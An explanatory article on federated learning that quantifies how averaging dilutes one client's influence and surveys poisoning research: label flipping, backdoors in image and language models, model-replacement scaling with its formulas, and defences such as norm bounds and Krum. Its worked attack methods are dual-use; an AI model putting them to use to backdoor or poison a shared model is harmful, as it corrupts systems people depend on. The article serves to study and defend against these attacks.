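# How much one client can change a federated model: dilution by averaging and the measurement of client influence

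## How federated learning combines the work of many clients

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Clients download the model from a central server, train it further on their own data and send back the results, which the server merges into a new version. The name comes from a Google paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), whose main example was the phone keyboard. What people type is excellent training material for word prediction, but it includes passwords and private messages that nobody should have to hand over.

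This privacy means that the server has to accept work it cannot check from clients it does not control, and with millions of clients, some are likely to be malicious. People usually expect averaging to limit the harm, because one contribution among thousands should change the model little. How well it does so depends on how the server averages the contributions.

### One round

In ordinary gradient descent, a program takes a small batch of examples, works out how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Federated learning breaks this process into rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round. The server selects some of the available clients, which for phones usually means those that are plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. Each selected client downloads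 the current global model and a training program, then runs gradient descent on its own data for m local steps. With batches of 10, one pass through the data takes 10 steps for a client with 100 examples and 60 for a client with 600. The client then uploads its local model or, equivalently, its update, which is the local model minus the global model it downloaded. Once enough clients have reported, the server stops waiting for the rest, combines the results and starts the next round from the new model.

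The standard rule for combining them is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Write w for the global model at the start of the round, w_k for the local model that client k returns, n_k for the number of examples client k holds, and n_sel for the total number of examples held by all the clients selected in that round. Then

new global model = Σ p_k · w_k, with p_k = n_k / n_sel,

where the sum runs over the selected clients. The number p_k is client k's share. Because the shares add up to one, the same rule in terms of updates is

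new global model = w + Σ p_k · (w_k − w).

(The pseudocode of McMahan and colleagues has the sum running over the whole population of clients, with n as everyone's examples, although only the selected clients train in a given round. Dividing by the selected clients' total is what makes the result a true average.)

Suppose the server selects three clients, with 100, 300 and 600 examples. The total is 1,000, so the shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Take a single parameter whose value in the global model is 2.0, and suppose that after local training the three clients return 3.0, 2.2 and 1.9. The new value is

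0.1 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.10.

Their updates were +1.0, +0.2 and −0.1, and the weighted sum is +0.10, as expected. The smallest client changed its own copy of the parameter by 1.0 but the global model by only 0.1. The other two clients' weighted updates cancelled out. Training a real model repeats this arithmetic for each of its d parameters, which may number in the millions.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained models may not produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. When the two networks in a pair started from different random values, their average was a bad model. When both started from the same values, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg always uses a shared starting point, since every selected client begins the round from the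 same global model. The experiment used small networks and does not prove that averaging will always work, but the method has worked well in practice.

In many systems, the server now controls how far the model moves in the direction of the averaged update. In the simplest version, the server multiplies the update by a step size η before adding it to the old model; η = 1 gives plain FedAvg. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists FedAvg and such variants among the most popular algorithms in real deployments.

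### Phones and institutions

Deployments fall loosely into two groups. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other consumer devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them selected each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model stops improving. A given phone will probably take part only once or a few times, and the server generally has no identifier it can use to select a particular phone again. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, between 2 and about 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and all of them usually take part in every round.

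Google's Gboard keyboard is probably the best documented cross-device case. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that federated learning had become the default method for training the keyboard's language models on user data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese model trained this way, which used 6,500 devices per round for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Those rounds had 19.5 million places in total, filled by 8.5 million devices, so a contributing device took part a little more than twice on average. About 35.5 million devices were available at some point, and those available often, or at hours when few others were, were more likely to be selected.

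Google has since changed the design. In the production system that Daly and colleagues describe, the phone encrypts its training data and uploads them instead of computing an update. A published program then does the training on the server side inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of hardware that hide their contents even from the machine's operator. For a comparable Japanese model, 17.8 million uploads arrived in about six days, and all were used in training. Google still counts this as federated learning, under a definition that its researchers revised in 2024 to depend on who controls the data. The system would not satisfy the 2019 definition, which requires raw data to stay with the client. A compromised phone in the new system can still upload false data, but it has no update to tamper with. Most research on attacks is based on the older design, as are the definitions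 below. That design is still used in Meta's Papaya system, where the devices compute the gradients themselves.

Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes cross-silo networks run by Apheris, an AI company that serves the pharmaceutical industry. In one, nine drug companies work together on models for structural biology. Another connects several hospitals, with data from more than 50,000 patients. In the service that Apheris now offers with Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems, each hospital trains locally and sends its parameters to a cloud in Germany, where Apheris combines them into a global model. These are the companies' own descriptions of a product and should be read as an announcement. Cross-silo learning has had less attention than the phone systems. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025),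 an interview study with practitioners, classes the most prominent production systems as cross-device.

An attacker who controls one phone contributes a tiny share of a round and may never take part in another, while an attacker who controls one of ten hospitals contributes a large share of every round.

### Why the server sees so little

Two features of federated learning make a client's contribution hard to judge from the outside, even for a server that wants to.

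Clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that their datasets follow different distributions. One person types about football in Portuguese, for example, and another about tax law in English. The data would be independent and identically distributed, or IID, if all the examples were shuffled together and dealt out to clients at random. McMahan and colleagues compare the two cases using the average error that training tries to reduce. With IID data, the error on one client's data is, in expectation, the same function of the model's parameters as the error on everyone's data, but with non-IID data it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of that function. Honest clients will therefore push the parameters in different directions, and an update that looks strange may come from someone with unusual but genuine data.

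Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method in which clients disguise their updates so that the server can recover only the sum. This protects privacy, since an individual update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. In the three-client example, each client could multiply its update by its number of examples, giving +100, +60 and −60. The server would recover only the total, +100 over 1,000 examples, and divide to get the same +0.10. According to the 2024 review by Daly and colleagues, an efficient version handles models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round, and Google has used it for Gboard and for text selection on Android. The guarantee covers an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

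Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, which protects dishonest clients as well as honest ones. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue that this makes their attack easier, because the server can neither notice an abnormal update nor trace it to its sender. The server can still test the resulting global model, but by then the clients' contributions are mixed.

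### Ways to attack the model

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training, and an attacker can do it at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data, and the client's software then computes an update from that data in the normal way. In a label-flipping attack on handwritten digits, the attacker relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. For example, malware on a phone might run the training as instructed and then reverse the sign of the update before uploading it.

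Model poisoning gives the attacker much more freedom than data poisoning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. Its gradient with respect to x is always either 0 or 1, so an attacker who controls only the data can produce only those two values, while one who controls the update can send any number, such as 50 or minus a million. In a real network, too, a model-poisoning attacker can send some updates that no possible dataset would produce. However, data poisoning doesn't require breaking into the client's software, so an attacker can plausibly do it on more devices.

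Attacks also differ in purpose. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Examples from Bagdasaryan and colleagues include an image classifier that works normally except that it labels cars with a racing stripe as birds, and a keyboard that completes a particular sentence with the attacker's word. With backdoors of this type, the attacker does not need to alter the photograph or sentence later, because the stripe or phrase is already there. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse on everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a model for handwritten characters that reaches 85% accuracy without interference and between 78% and 82% under attack, depending on how many clients the attacker controls.

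Both kinds of attack are hard to detect. Someone who tests a backdoored model on ordinary inputs will find nothing wrong with it. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy, but the operator has no unattacked model for comparison and, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, may conclude that 80% is the best accuracy the task allows.

### What a compromised client controls

Most of this research uses a threat model close to the one that Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out. The attacker fully controls one or a few clients, including their training data and training procedure, such as the number of passes and the size of the steps. The attacker can also alter the finished local model at will before uploading it, and can change tactics from one round to the next. Whenever the server selects a compromised client, the attacker receives the current global model and can design the upload around it. Outside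 those rounds, the attacker sees less. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model in training is not the one that the device uses day to day, so the attacker learns little about the model under attack by probing the working keyboard.

The attacker does not control the averaging rule or the other clients, which are usually assumed to train correctly on genuine data. The server chooses which clients take part in each round.

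How much of this applies to a particular system depends on how it is built. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed in 2018 that existing frameworks did not check whether a client had trained as instructed. Intel's OpenFL was built to add this check. It runs the client's training inside protected hardware so that the server can verify the code before accepting an update. This check works against model poisoning, but not against a client that runs the right code on false data.

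In the standard picture, a compromised client can put anything it likes into one term of a weighted sum, but only in the rounds for which the server selects it. The first problem is to determine how far that term can move the global model, both in a single round and over the whole of training. The second is to measure this effect when the data are out of reach and the individual updates may be hidden as well. Fed-Influence, the main method covered here for the second problem, starts by comparing the global model with the one that training would have produced without the client.

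## How averaging shrinks one client's effect

Dilution is the shrinking of one client's effect on the global model. It happens partly because the server multiplies the client's update by a small share when averaging, and partly because later rounds overwrite what the client added. The effect of averaging can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but researchers have had to measure the overwriting because it depends on the other clients' data and on what the client was trying to teach the model.

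### The arithmetic of a small share

When the server selects client k, the client moves the global model by its share times its update:

p_k · (w_k − w).

If the server also uses a step size η, the share becomes η · n_k / n_sel. In a round of 1,000 clients with datasets of equal size and η = 1, each client has a share of 1/1,000.

In a network of phones, a client also sits out most rounds. Suppose the server picks S = 1,000 of N = 1,000,000 equal clients at random each round. A given client takes part in about one round in 1,000, with a share of 1/1,000 when it does, so its average share over all rounds is one in a million. The number picked per round does not affect this average, since S/N × 1/S = 1/N. If the server picked 10,000 clients instead, each would take part ten times as often with a tenth of the share.

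The average does not show, however, that the client contributes nothing for hundreds of rounds and then supplies a thousandth of a single round's update. Over 3,000 rounds, the length of the Japanese keyboard run that Daly and colleagues describe, it would appear three times on average and would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

An attacker with many clients appears more often. If a fraction f of a large population is malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is

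1 − (1 − f)^S.

For f = 1% and S = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Malicious fraction of all clients | 100 selected per round | 1,000 selected per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Random selection does little to keep out an attacker who can wait through many rounds. However large the rounds are, though, the malicious clients' combined share of the weight still averages only f, the fraction of clients the attacker controls. An attacker with 1% of the clients has, on average, one client in a round of 100, and that client has 1% of the weight. Real selection isn't uniform, so some devices are more likely to be selected than others.

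### Why one client should not matter

The argument that a single client cannot do much harm has four premises:

- Its share is small.
- Its update is of ordinary size.
- The other updates do not push the same way.
- Later rounds overwrite what it added.

If all four premises hold, the client makes a small change, nobody adds to it, and further training removes it. Whether each premise holds depends on the system.

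A client's share of the average is small only if the round includes many clients and the client can't manipulate its own weight. With four equal hospitals, each has a quarter of the weight. FedAvg also weights clients by dataset size, and the server usually has to rely on the size each client reports. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a compromised client could raise its share by lying about how much data it has. Suppose 100 clients hold 100 examples each and one of them claims to hold 9,900. Its share rises from 1% to 50%. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) mentions the same weakness and uses a version of FedAvg without the size weights. Equal weights prevent this manipulation, but they count a client with ten examples as much as one with ten thousand.

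A client's update will be of ordinary size only if the client runs the training program as intended or the server enforces a limit. Data poisoning mostly keeps the update at an ordinary size, but a model-poisoning attacker can multiply the update before sending it. The model-replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues does this to compensate for the client's small share of the average.

How much averaging shrinks an attacker's effect depends on the other clients' updates. An attacker may control several clients that all push towards the same false answer. A lone attacker also does better when the honest clients have no data on the targeted inputs than when their data contradict the false answer. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) included this in its experiments by letting honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker was targeting. If the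 attacker wants certain green cars labelled as birds, for instance, some honest clients have pictures of those cars labelled as cars. In these experiments, the attack's success depended largely on the fraction of clients that were malicious.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) shows how much this opposition can matter. Malicious clients relabelled images of circles as donuts to make the global model repeat the mistake. Without an attack, the model called 3 of 500 test circles donuts after 50 rounds. It made no more of these mistakes when half of the clients were malicious and held 50.1% of the total FedAvg weight. In another run, only three clients were malicious, but they held 64.3% of the circle images, and the error rate rose to 12.6%. Total weight was a poor guide to the outcome because most of it came from images of other things. On circles, the honest clients outweighed the attackers in the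 first run but not in the second. The attack remained weak even when the attackers held a clear majority of the circle data.

Later honest updates overwrite an attacker's update only if they change the same parameters. An attacker's update in the last round is not overwritten, because no training follows it. An attacker who returns often may also restore the planted behaviour faster than honest clients remove it.

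### Early evidence from data poisoning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested dilution in 2018, mainly to show how much better their own attack did. In their baseline, malicious clients trained on a mixture of correct and poisoned examples and sent back the results without scaling them up. The server averaged the results as usual.

The baseline experiments covered two tasks: image classification on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients and 10 selected per round, and next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 83,293 clients and 100 selected per round. In both, the server gave each selected client's update a weight of 1/100. This is plain averaging for the word task, but for the image task it is a tenth of the weight plain FedAvg would give each of the ten clients, because the server moved only a tenth of the way towards the average. That weakened a single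 poisoned update, but it also slowed the honest updates that followed.

When the attacker had only one round, the baseline, data poisoning, failed to plant a working backdoor. Repeated attacks could succeed, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker needed about 20% of the clients to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. At 20%, an average round of ten clients includes two malicious ones, and about nine rounds in ten include at least one. Data poisoning failed completely with a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels, which was meant to make the model classify any image as a bird. The model classified 10% of the marked images as birds, the same as the share that actually were birds.

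The number of malicious clients that data poisoning needs on the word-prediction task is uncertain. The preprint's introduction gives 400 out of 80,000 clients, or 0.5%, for 50% accuracy on the backdoor. Its results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000 clients, for a similar effect, and another version of the preprint gives 4,000. The abstract of the version published in 2020 includes none of these numbers. The difference matters if the result is used as a threshold, because malicious clients would appear in about 39% of rounds at 0.5% and about 92% at 2.5%. By any of these figures, an attacker limited to poisoned data needed hundreds or thousands of clients on this task, but it seems unwise to conclude anything more precise.

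These were small models by current standards, but the number of affected clients also matters in language models. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studied instruction tuning, in which clients train an existing language model further on instructions paired with good responses. The researchers poisoned a tenth of the examples on each affected client and varied how many clients were affected. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when 10% of clients were affected and more than 60% of the time when 40% were, while performance on the ordinary task stayed about the same. Apparently, each affected client didn't need many poisoned examples, because in a separate test the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time with 2% of an affected client's examples poisoned.

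*FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated fine-tuning of large language models, also reports results for a standard backdoor under plain FedAvg. In one set of runs, the backdoor succeeded 13% of the time with one compromised client, 15% with two and 73% with three. The defence's reported error rates are consistent with a group of about ten clients. If so, the jump came as the compromised share rose from about 20% to 30%. This is one attack in one setting, so the exact position of the jump probably means little, but the result gives reason to doubt that harm always grows in proportion to the attacker's share. A model's parameters can move some way towards the backdoor before its answers change much, and a little more movement may then change many of them.

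Both language-model experiments support dilution in that a small group had much less effect than a larger one. But the attacker had a far larger share of the training than a few phones would have in a population of millions, so neither experiment measured what one client in a million can do.

### Why planted behaviour fades

A simplified calculation shows how opposition from honest clients affects both planting and forgetting. Take one number x that describes the model's behaviour, where 0 is the honest value and 1 is the attacker's target. A fraction f of the clients is malicious and pulls x towards 1. A fraction h holds honest data on the matter and pulls x towards 0. The remaining clients have no relevant data and leave x alone. If every client that pulls closes a fraction c of the gap in its own copy, and all shares are equal, the average change per round is

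c · [f · (1 − x) − h · x].

The two pulls balance at x = f / (f + h). If 1% of clients are malicious and all the others hold relevant data, x settles at 0.01. If only 1% of clients hold relevant honest data, x settles at 0.5, even though the share of malicious clients is still 1%.

Once the malicious clients leave, only honest clients' updates still change x, multiplying it by 1 − c·h each round. For c = 0.1, half of the planted change disappears in about 7 rounds if 99% of clients counteract it, and in about 690 rounds if 1% do.

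In real networks, the same parameters serve many different inputs, so honest training can disturb a backdoor even if no honest client has ever seen its trigger. This may partly explain why the pixel pattern failed in the data-poisoning baseline. Under the formula above, a trigger that appears in nobody else's data should face no opposition, and repeated poisoning should eventually succeed. The calculation also assumes that the model's answers change smoothly with its parameters, which the language-model results make doubtful. It is still useful for showing why a small share can have a lasting effect.

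Bagdasaryan and colleagues give much the same explanation for their word-prediction backdoors. If a trigger sentence is rare, honest clients seldom update the parameters connected with it, so those parameters stay close to the values the attacker gave them. Honest clients update the parameters for common triggers more often, so those backdoors fade sooner.

These backdoors were also easier to plant when the phrase contained a rarer word. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker needed an update with a length (the overall size of the change across all parameters) of 53.3. Replacing "is", which occurs about 8.6 million times in the Reddit data, with "tastes", which occurs about 11,000 times, reduced the length to 26.7. Both updates were already scaled up for a model-replacement attack, so the comparison between them is more meaningful than either value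 alone.

Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters under ordinary, centralised training. The number needed stayed nearly constant as the models and their training data grew, so the attack still worked when the malicious documents were a much smaller fraction of the data. The result doesn't transfer directly to federated learning, where the server averages the results of whole rounds of local training and may never select the attacker's clients. But it is another reason not to assume that a tiny share of the data has only a tiny effect on behaviour, at least for triggers that clean data do not contradict.

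How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor at different points in a training run of 10,000 rounds, using model replacement so that it started out strong each time. Backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, all clients' updates move the model toward common patterns, such as frequent words, and add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later, each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of that client's data, which largely cancel out in the average.

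Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) similarly argue, in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, that if a few compromised clients send ordinary updates, averaging will dilute the backdoor and the model will soon forget it. In their view, the attacker therefore has reason to wait until the model has nearly converged and the honest updates cancel out. Honest updates that cancel out also stop correcting the model, so training a nearly finished model for thousands more rounds may remove much less of a planted behaviour than one would expect from the number of rounds.

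### How long it takes

Recent experiments have measured forgetting by letting malicious clients take part for a while, then removing them and continuing training with only honest clients. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) did this on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and a defence in place, removing the attackers after round 400. Two older kinds of backdoor declined gradually, while the kind introduced in the paper remained highly accurate.

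*SPA* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Three malicious clients could attack between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and training then continued to round 3,000. The new backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds after the attack, outlasting the older attacks used for comparison. The paper attributes the older attacks' decline to a conflict between their updates and the honest ones. The new attack ties the trigger to features that the model already associates with the target class, so ordinary training is less likely to remove it. Both papers tested attacks they had introduced themselves, so the favorable results are not surprising. Still, they show that a backdoor is not always overwritten, even when hundreds of honest rounds follow.

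A backdoor with a higher success rate can disappear sooner. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot incidents in surveillance video, while one malicious client tried to make the model treat incidents in low light as normal. They compared an attack in every round with an occasional one, and counted the backdoor as gone once its success rate fell below 25% and stayed there. Under FedAvg, the backdoor's success rate peaked at an average of 77% with the continuous attack and 57% with the occasional one. But in one direct comparison of two settings, the continuous backdoor was gone 53 rounds after the attack ended, while the occasional one took 250. Averaged over all the settings, the occasional backdoor lasted 336 rounds.

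Kaur and colleagues interpret this as the difference between a strong change that fades quickly and a gradual one that resists dilution. The experiment is a poor guide to phone networks. It had only four clients, all of which took part in every round. The malicious client had plenty of data, scaled its updates, and aimed them at parameters that honest clients seldom changed. The backdoor's persistence is therefore weak evidence of what a client with a small share and an ordinary update could achieve.

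*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, tested two language models, a next-word model trained on Reddit posts and a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. In both cases the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, used model replacement and attacked for 200 rounds, starting at round 5,001 for the Reddit model and round 2,001 for the sentiment model. The backdoors worked more than 95% of the time during the attack and for the 200 attack-free rounds that followed. The experiment ended there, so the backdoors may have lasted much longer. The attack began late in training and its updates were much larger than ordinary ones, so two of the conditions for dilution were missing.

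## When dilution fails

Two of the assumptions behind dilution, that a client's update is of ordinary size and that its share of the average is small, depend on the client's honesty. A compromised client can undo the dilution either by sending an arbitrarily large update or, under plain FedAvg, by overstating the size of its dataset, which the server uses to calculate the client's share.

### Scaling up the update

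In a model-replacement attack, a client enlarges its update until the averaged model becomes the attacker's own. Suppose the attacker has trained a model x with the planted behaviour and controls a client with share p. The honest form of its update would be x − w. The client sends b · (x − w) instead, where b is the scaling factor, and the server averages as usual:

new global model = w + p · b · (x − w) + H.

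Here H is the honest clients' contribution, the sum of their updates weighted by their shares. If b = 1/p, then p · b = 1, the two copies of w cancel, and

new global model = x + H.

The attacker's share has dropped out. (If the server uses a step size η, the attacker needs b = 1/(η · p), and H also shrinks or grows by η.)

In a round of 100 clients with equal datasets, p = 0.01. If a parameter is at 2.0 and the attacker wants it at 3.0, an ordinary update of +1.0 moves it by only 0.01, to 2.01. An update 100 times as large, +100, moves it by the full 1.0, to 3.0. If the other 99 clients' updates average +0.05, they add about 0.05 in both cases.

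A client with a smaller share of the average needs a larger factor b to cancel the dilution. One of four equal hospitals needs b = 4, and one phone in a round of 6,500 needs b = 6,500. Multiplying the update by a larger factor takes no extra data and almost no computing time, so a large round does not make this harder.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the attack and tested it on the image and word-prediction tasks described earlier. The malicious client's effective share was 1/100 in both, so they used b = 100. They ran five normal rounds, let one malicious client take part in a single round, and followed the model for 95 more. Accuracy on the backdoor rose immediately to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the ordinary task stayed the same. Poisoned data without scaling had failed to create a backdoor under these conditions.

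In the image model, the backdoor weakened soon after the attack and then partly recovered. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which led to a backdoored model very close to the global one, with few other backdoored models nearby. Honest clients took larger steps and moved the global model away from it, but later training tended to lead back to a model with the backdoor. The word-prediction model showed no such dip, because honest clients seldom change the parameters tied to a rare trigger. Even a fairly poor backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

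Twenty rounds is short in a run of thousands. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, which makes sense for a model that people use while training continues. If the operator releases only the final model, a backdoor planted halfway through has to last until training ends.

The attacker doesn't need to know its share exactly. In the word-prediction task, scaling factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and factors above 100 did not ruin the model's ordinary performance. A single update could also plant ten backdoors, each with at least 90% accuracy, while performance on the main task fell by less than 1%.

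The most quoted result is that compromising 8 of about 80,000 clients gave 50% average backdoor accuracy on word prediction. If the server selected 100 clients at random per round, one of those eight would appear in about one round in a hundred. Even a backdoor that never faded would then average only about 37% over 100 rounds, because the first malicious client would often be selected late or not at all. The 50% probably comes from placing an attacker in the run at fixed intervals. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* describes the earlier experiments this way. The result is therefore better evidence of how long the effect of one scaled update lasts than of how many clients an attacker would need to compromise.

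### Why no weighted average is safe

Changing the weights does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear combination of the clients' contributions can tolerate even one client that sends whatever it likes. The result also appears in the version published at that year's NeurIPS conference, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). The proof takes two sentences. Suppose the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ from the clients' vectors, with no weight equal to zero, and the attacker, who controls client n, wants the result to be some vector U. The attacker sends

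Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

and the sum is then exactly U.

It makes no difference whether λₙ is a quarter or a millionth. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which client was malicious.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows every honest vector, but an attacker who controls a compromised phone does not. Model replacement uses the same formula without the honest terms, so the attacker misses the target by H, roughly the change that one normal round of training would have made.

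Blanchard and colleagues considered machines that each compute a gradient and send it to a central server, but their argument is purely algebraic and applies equally to FedAvg's updates. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites this argument as a reason to score each client's trustworthiness before averaging, and *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat.

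Protecting the model therefore requires a nonlinear rule. Blanchard and colleagues proposed one called Krum. For each client's vector, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest n − f − 2 others, where f is the number of malicious clients to tolerate, and it adopts the vector with the lowest total. Their guarantee requires that 2f + 2 < n and that all honest vectors come from the same distribution, but honest vectors come from different distributions when the data are non-IID. Krum also gives the selected vector a share of 1, so an attacker's update is not diluted if it is selected. In a test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues with 1,000 clients in the round, a tiny fraction of malicious clients was enough for Krum to select an attacker's model with high probability.

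The server can also take the median of each parameter instead of the mean, so that one extreme value has little effect. With non-IID data, the median discards much of what unusual but honest clients contribute. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of their word-prediction model from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Li and colleagues likewise describe such statistical rules as much weaker on non-IID data. Researchers have also designed attacks whose updates look like ordinary ones, so a server can't rely on detecting them.

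CARVY-FL is one of several methods that replace averaging across all clients with a vote. The server splits the clients into separate groups, trains one model per group, and has the models vote on each prediction. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can move only one vote from the right answer to a wrong one. If ten groups would have voted 7 to 3, one malicious client can reduce that to 6 to 4, and two can force a tie. But each model learns from only a tenth of the clients, so a malicious client's share of its group is about ten times its share of all clients. Nakada and colleagues report that mixing clients with different data in each group let the vote tolerate nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping did.

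### Two doubts about scaling

The formula x + H describes a successful replacement only if H is small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect this late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did not see this cancellation in their experiments. They replaced the full factor N with one between 1 and N, and found that the best value was larger when the clients' datasets were more similar.

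The number of clients may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues' experiments on images of digits and clothing used ten clients, all of which took part in every round. If honest updates of equal length pointed in random directions, the average of nine would be about a third as long as a single update, while the average of 99 would be about a tenth as long. Early in training, honest updates also tend to point the same way.

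Wu and colleagues' observation counts against the exact formula more than against the attack. Even with their smaller factor, the backdoor in the digit model worked more than 98% of the time by the end of training. Their attacker took part in every round and didn't need to replace the model in one step. A large H would be a more serious obstacle for an attacker with only one chance, early in training.

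In an appendix to *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) multiplied the malicious models' weights by 5 and by 10. The attack succeeded only slightly more often than without scaling, and the model's accuracy fell. This appears to contradict the single-shot results.

In the paper's main set-up, however, half of the clients in each round were malicious. If the appendix used the same set-up, the attackers had a combined share of about 0.5 and needed a factor of only 2. Factors of 5 and 10 would have moved the model 2.5 and 5 times the intended distance, which could explain the lost accuracy. Overshooting may not be the whole explanation, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not see such damage when they used larger factors than necessary. In any case, attackers with half of the weight have little dilution to overcome, so the test is weak evidence about a client with 1% of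 the weight.

Zawad and colleagues also argue that scaling is hard in practice, because privacy mechanisms limit it and oversized updates stand out. Whether they are right depends on the limits the server enforces.

### What a norm bound restores

A norm bound is a limit M on the length of each update. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all d parameters. The server leaves shorter updates alone and shrinks longer ones to length M without changing their direction:

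bounded update = update / max(1, length of update / M).

This step is not linear, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. A client can now move the global model directly by at most p · M in one round, or η · p · M with a server step size η. In the earlier example, with M = 1, the server shrinks the attacker's +100 to +1, and the parameter moves to 2.01 instead of 3.0. With M = 3, it moves to 2.03.

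The bound restores dilution, but this helps only if the client's share was already small. The table assumes that the attacker's model is one ordinary update's length away from the global model, M is twice that length, the attacker takes part in every round, and no other client's updates counteract the attacker's.

| Attacker's client | Share | Factor for full replacement without a bound | Distance covered per round with the bound | Rounds to cover the whole distance |
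|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4 equal hospitals | 25% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| One of 100 equal clients | 1% | 100 | 2% | 50 |
| One of 6,500 phones | 0.015% | 6,500 | 0.03% | 3,250 |

A phone that takes part two or three times comes nowhere near its target, but a hospital reaches it in the second round.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested norm bounds on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients selected per round. The attacker controlled one client in every round, knew the bound, and wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 barely affected honest clients. That bound stopped the attack with almost no drop in performance on the main task, but a bound of 5 failed to stop it. With 30 clients of equal weight, the attacker had to multiply its update by about 30 to offset the averaging,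 so to stay within a bound of 3, its model had to be within 0.1 of the global model before scaling.

The gap between a bound that worked and one that failed was small, and the researchers give no general method for choosing the bound, M. A bound that is too loose leaves the attacker much of its advantage, while one that is too tight removes part of the contribution of honest clients with unusual data. Adding a little random noise to the model helped in the case where a bound of 5 alone had failed.

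An attacker's update can also stay within a bound on total length and still be unusual in other ways. Suppose an honest update changes each of a million parameters by 0.001, which gives it a length of 1. An attacker limited to the same length can change a single parameter by 1, a thousand times as much as the honest client changed it, and leave the rest alone.

### What the bound leaves open

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) say that norm bounds are necessary to defend against model replacement and that industrial systems have widely adopted them. They also argue that people have overestimated how much protection these bounds give. A norm bound limits the size of each client's update in each round, but an attacker can still use many clients or take part in many rounds.

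With K malicious clients in a round, the limit on their joint effect rises from p · M to K · p · M. This matters more the further M exceeds the length of a typical honest update. If M is three times that length, each malicious client can change the model as much as three honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against a bound combined with noise, in a round of 1,000 clients. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 of them (5%), though it worked better for some trigger sentences than for others. Without a bound, a single client had been enough. Settings strict enough to defeat the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

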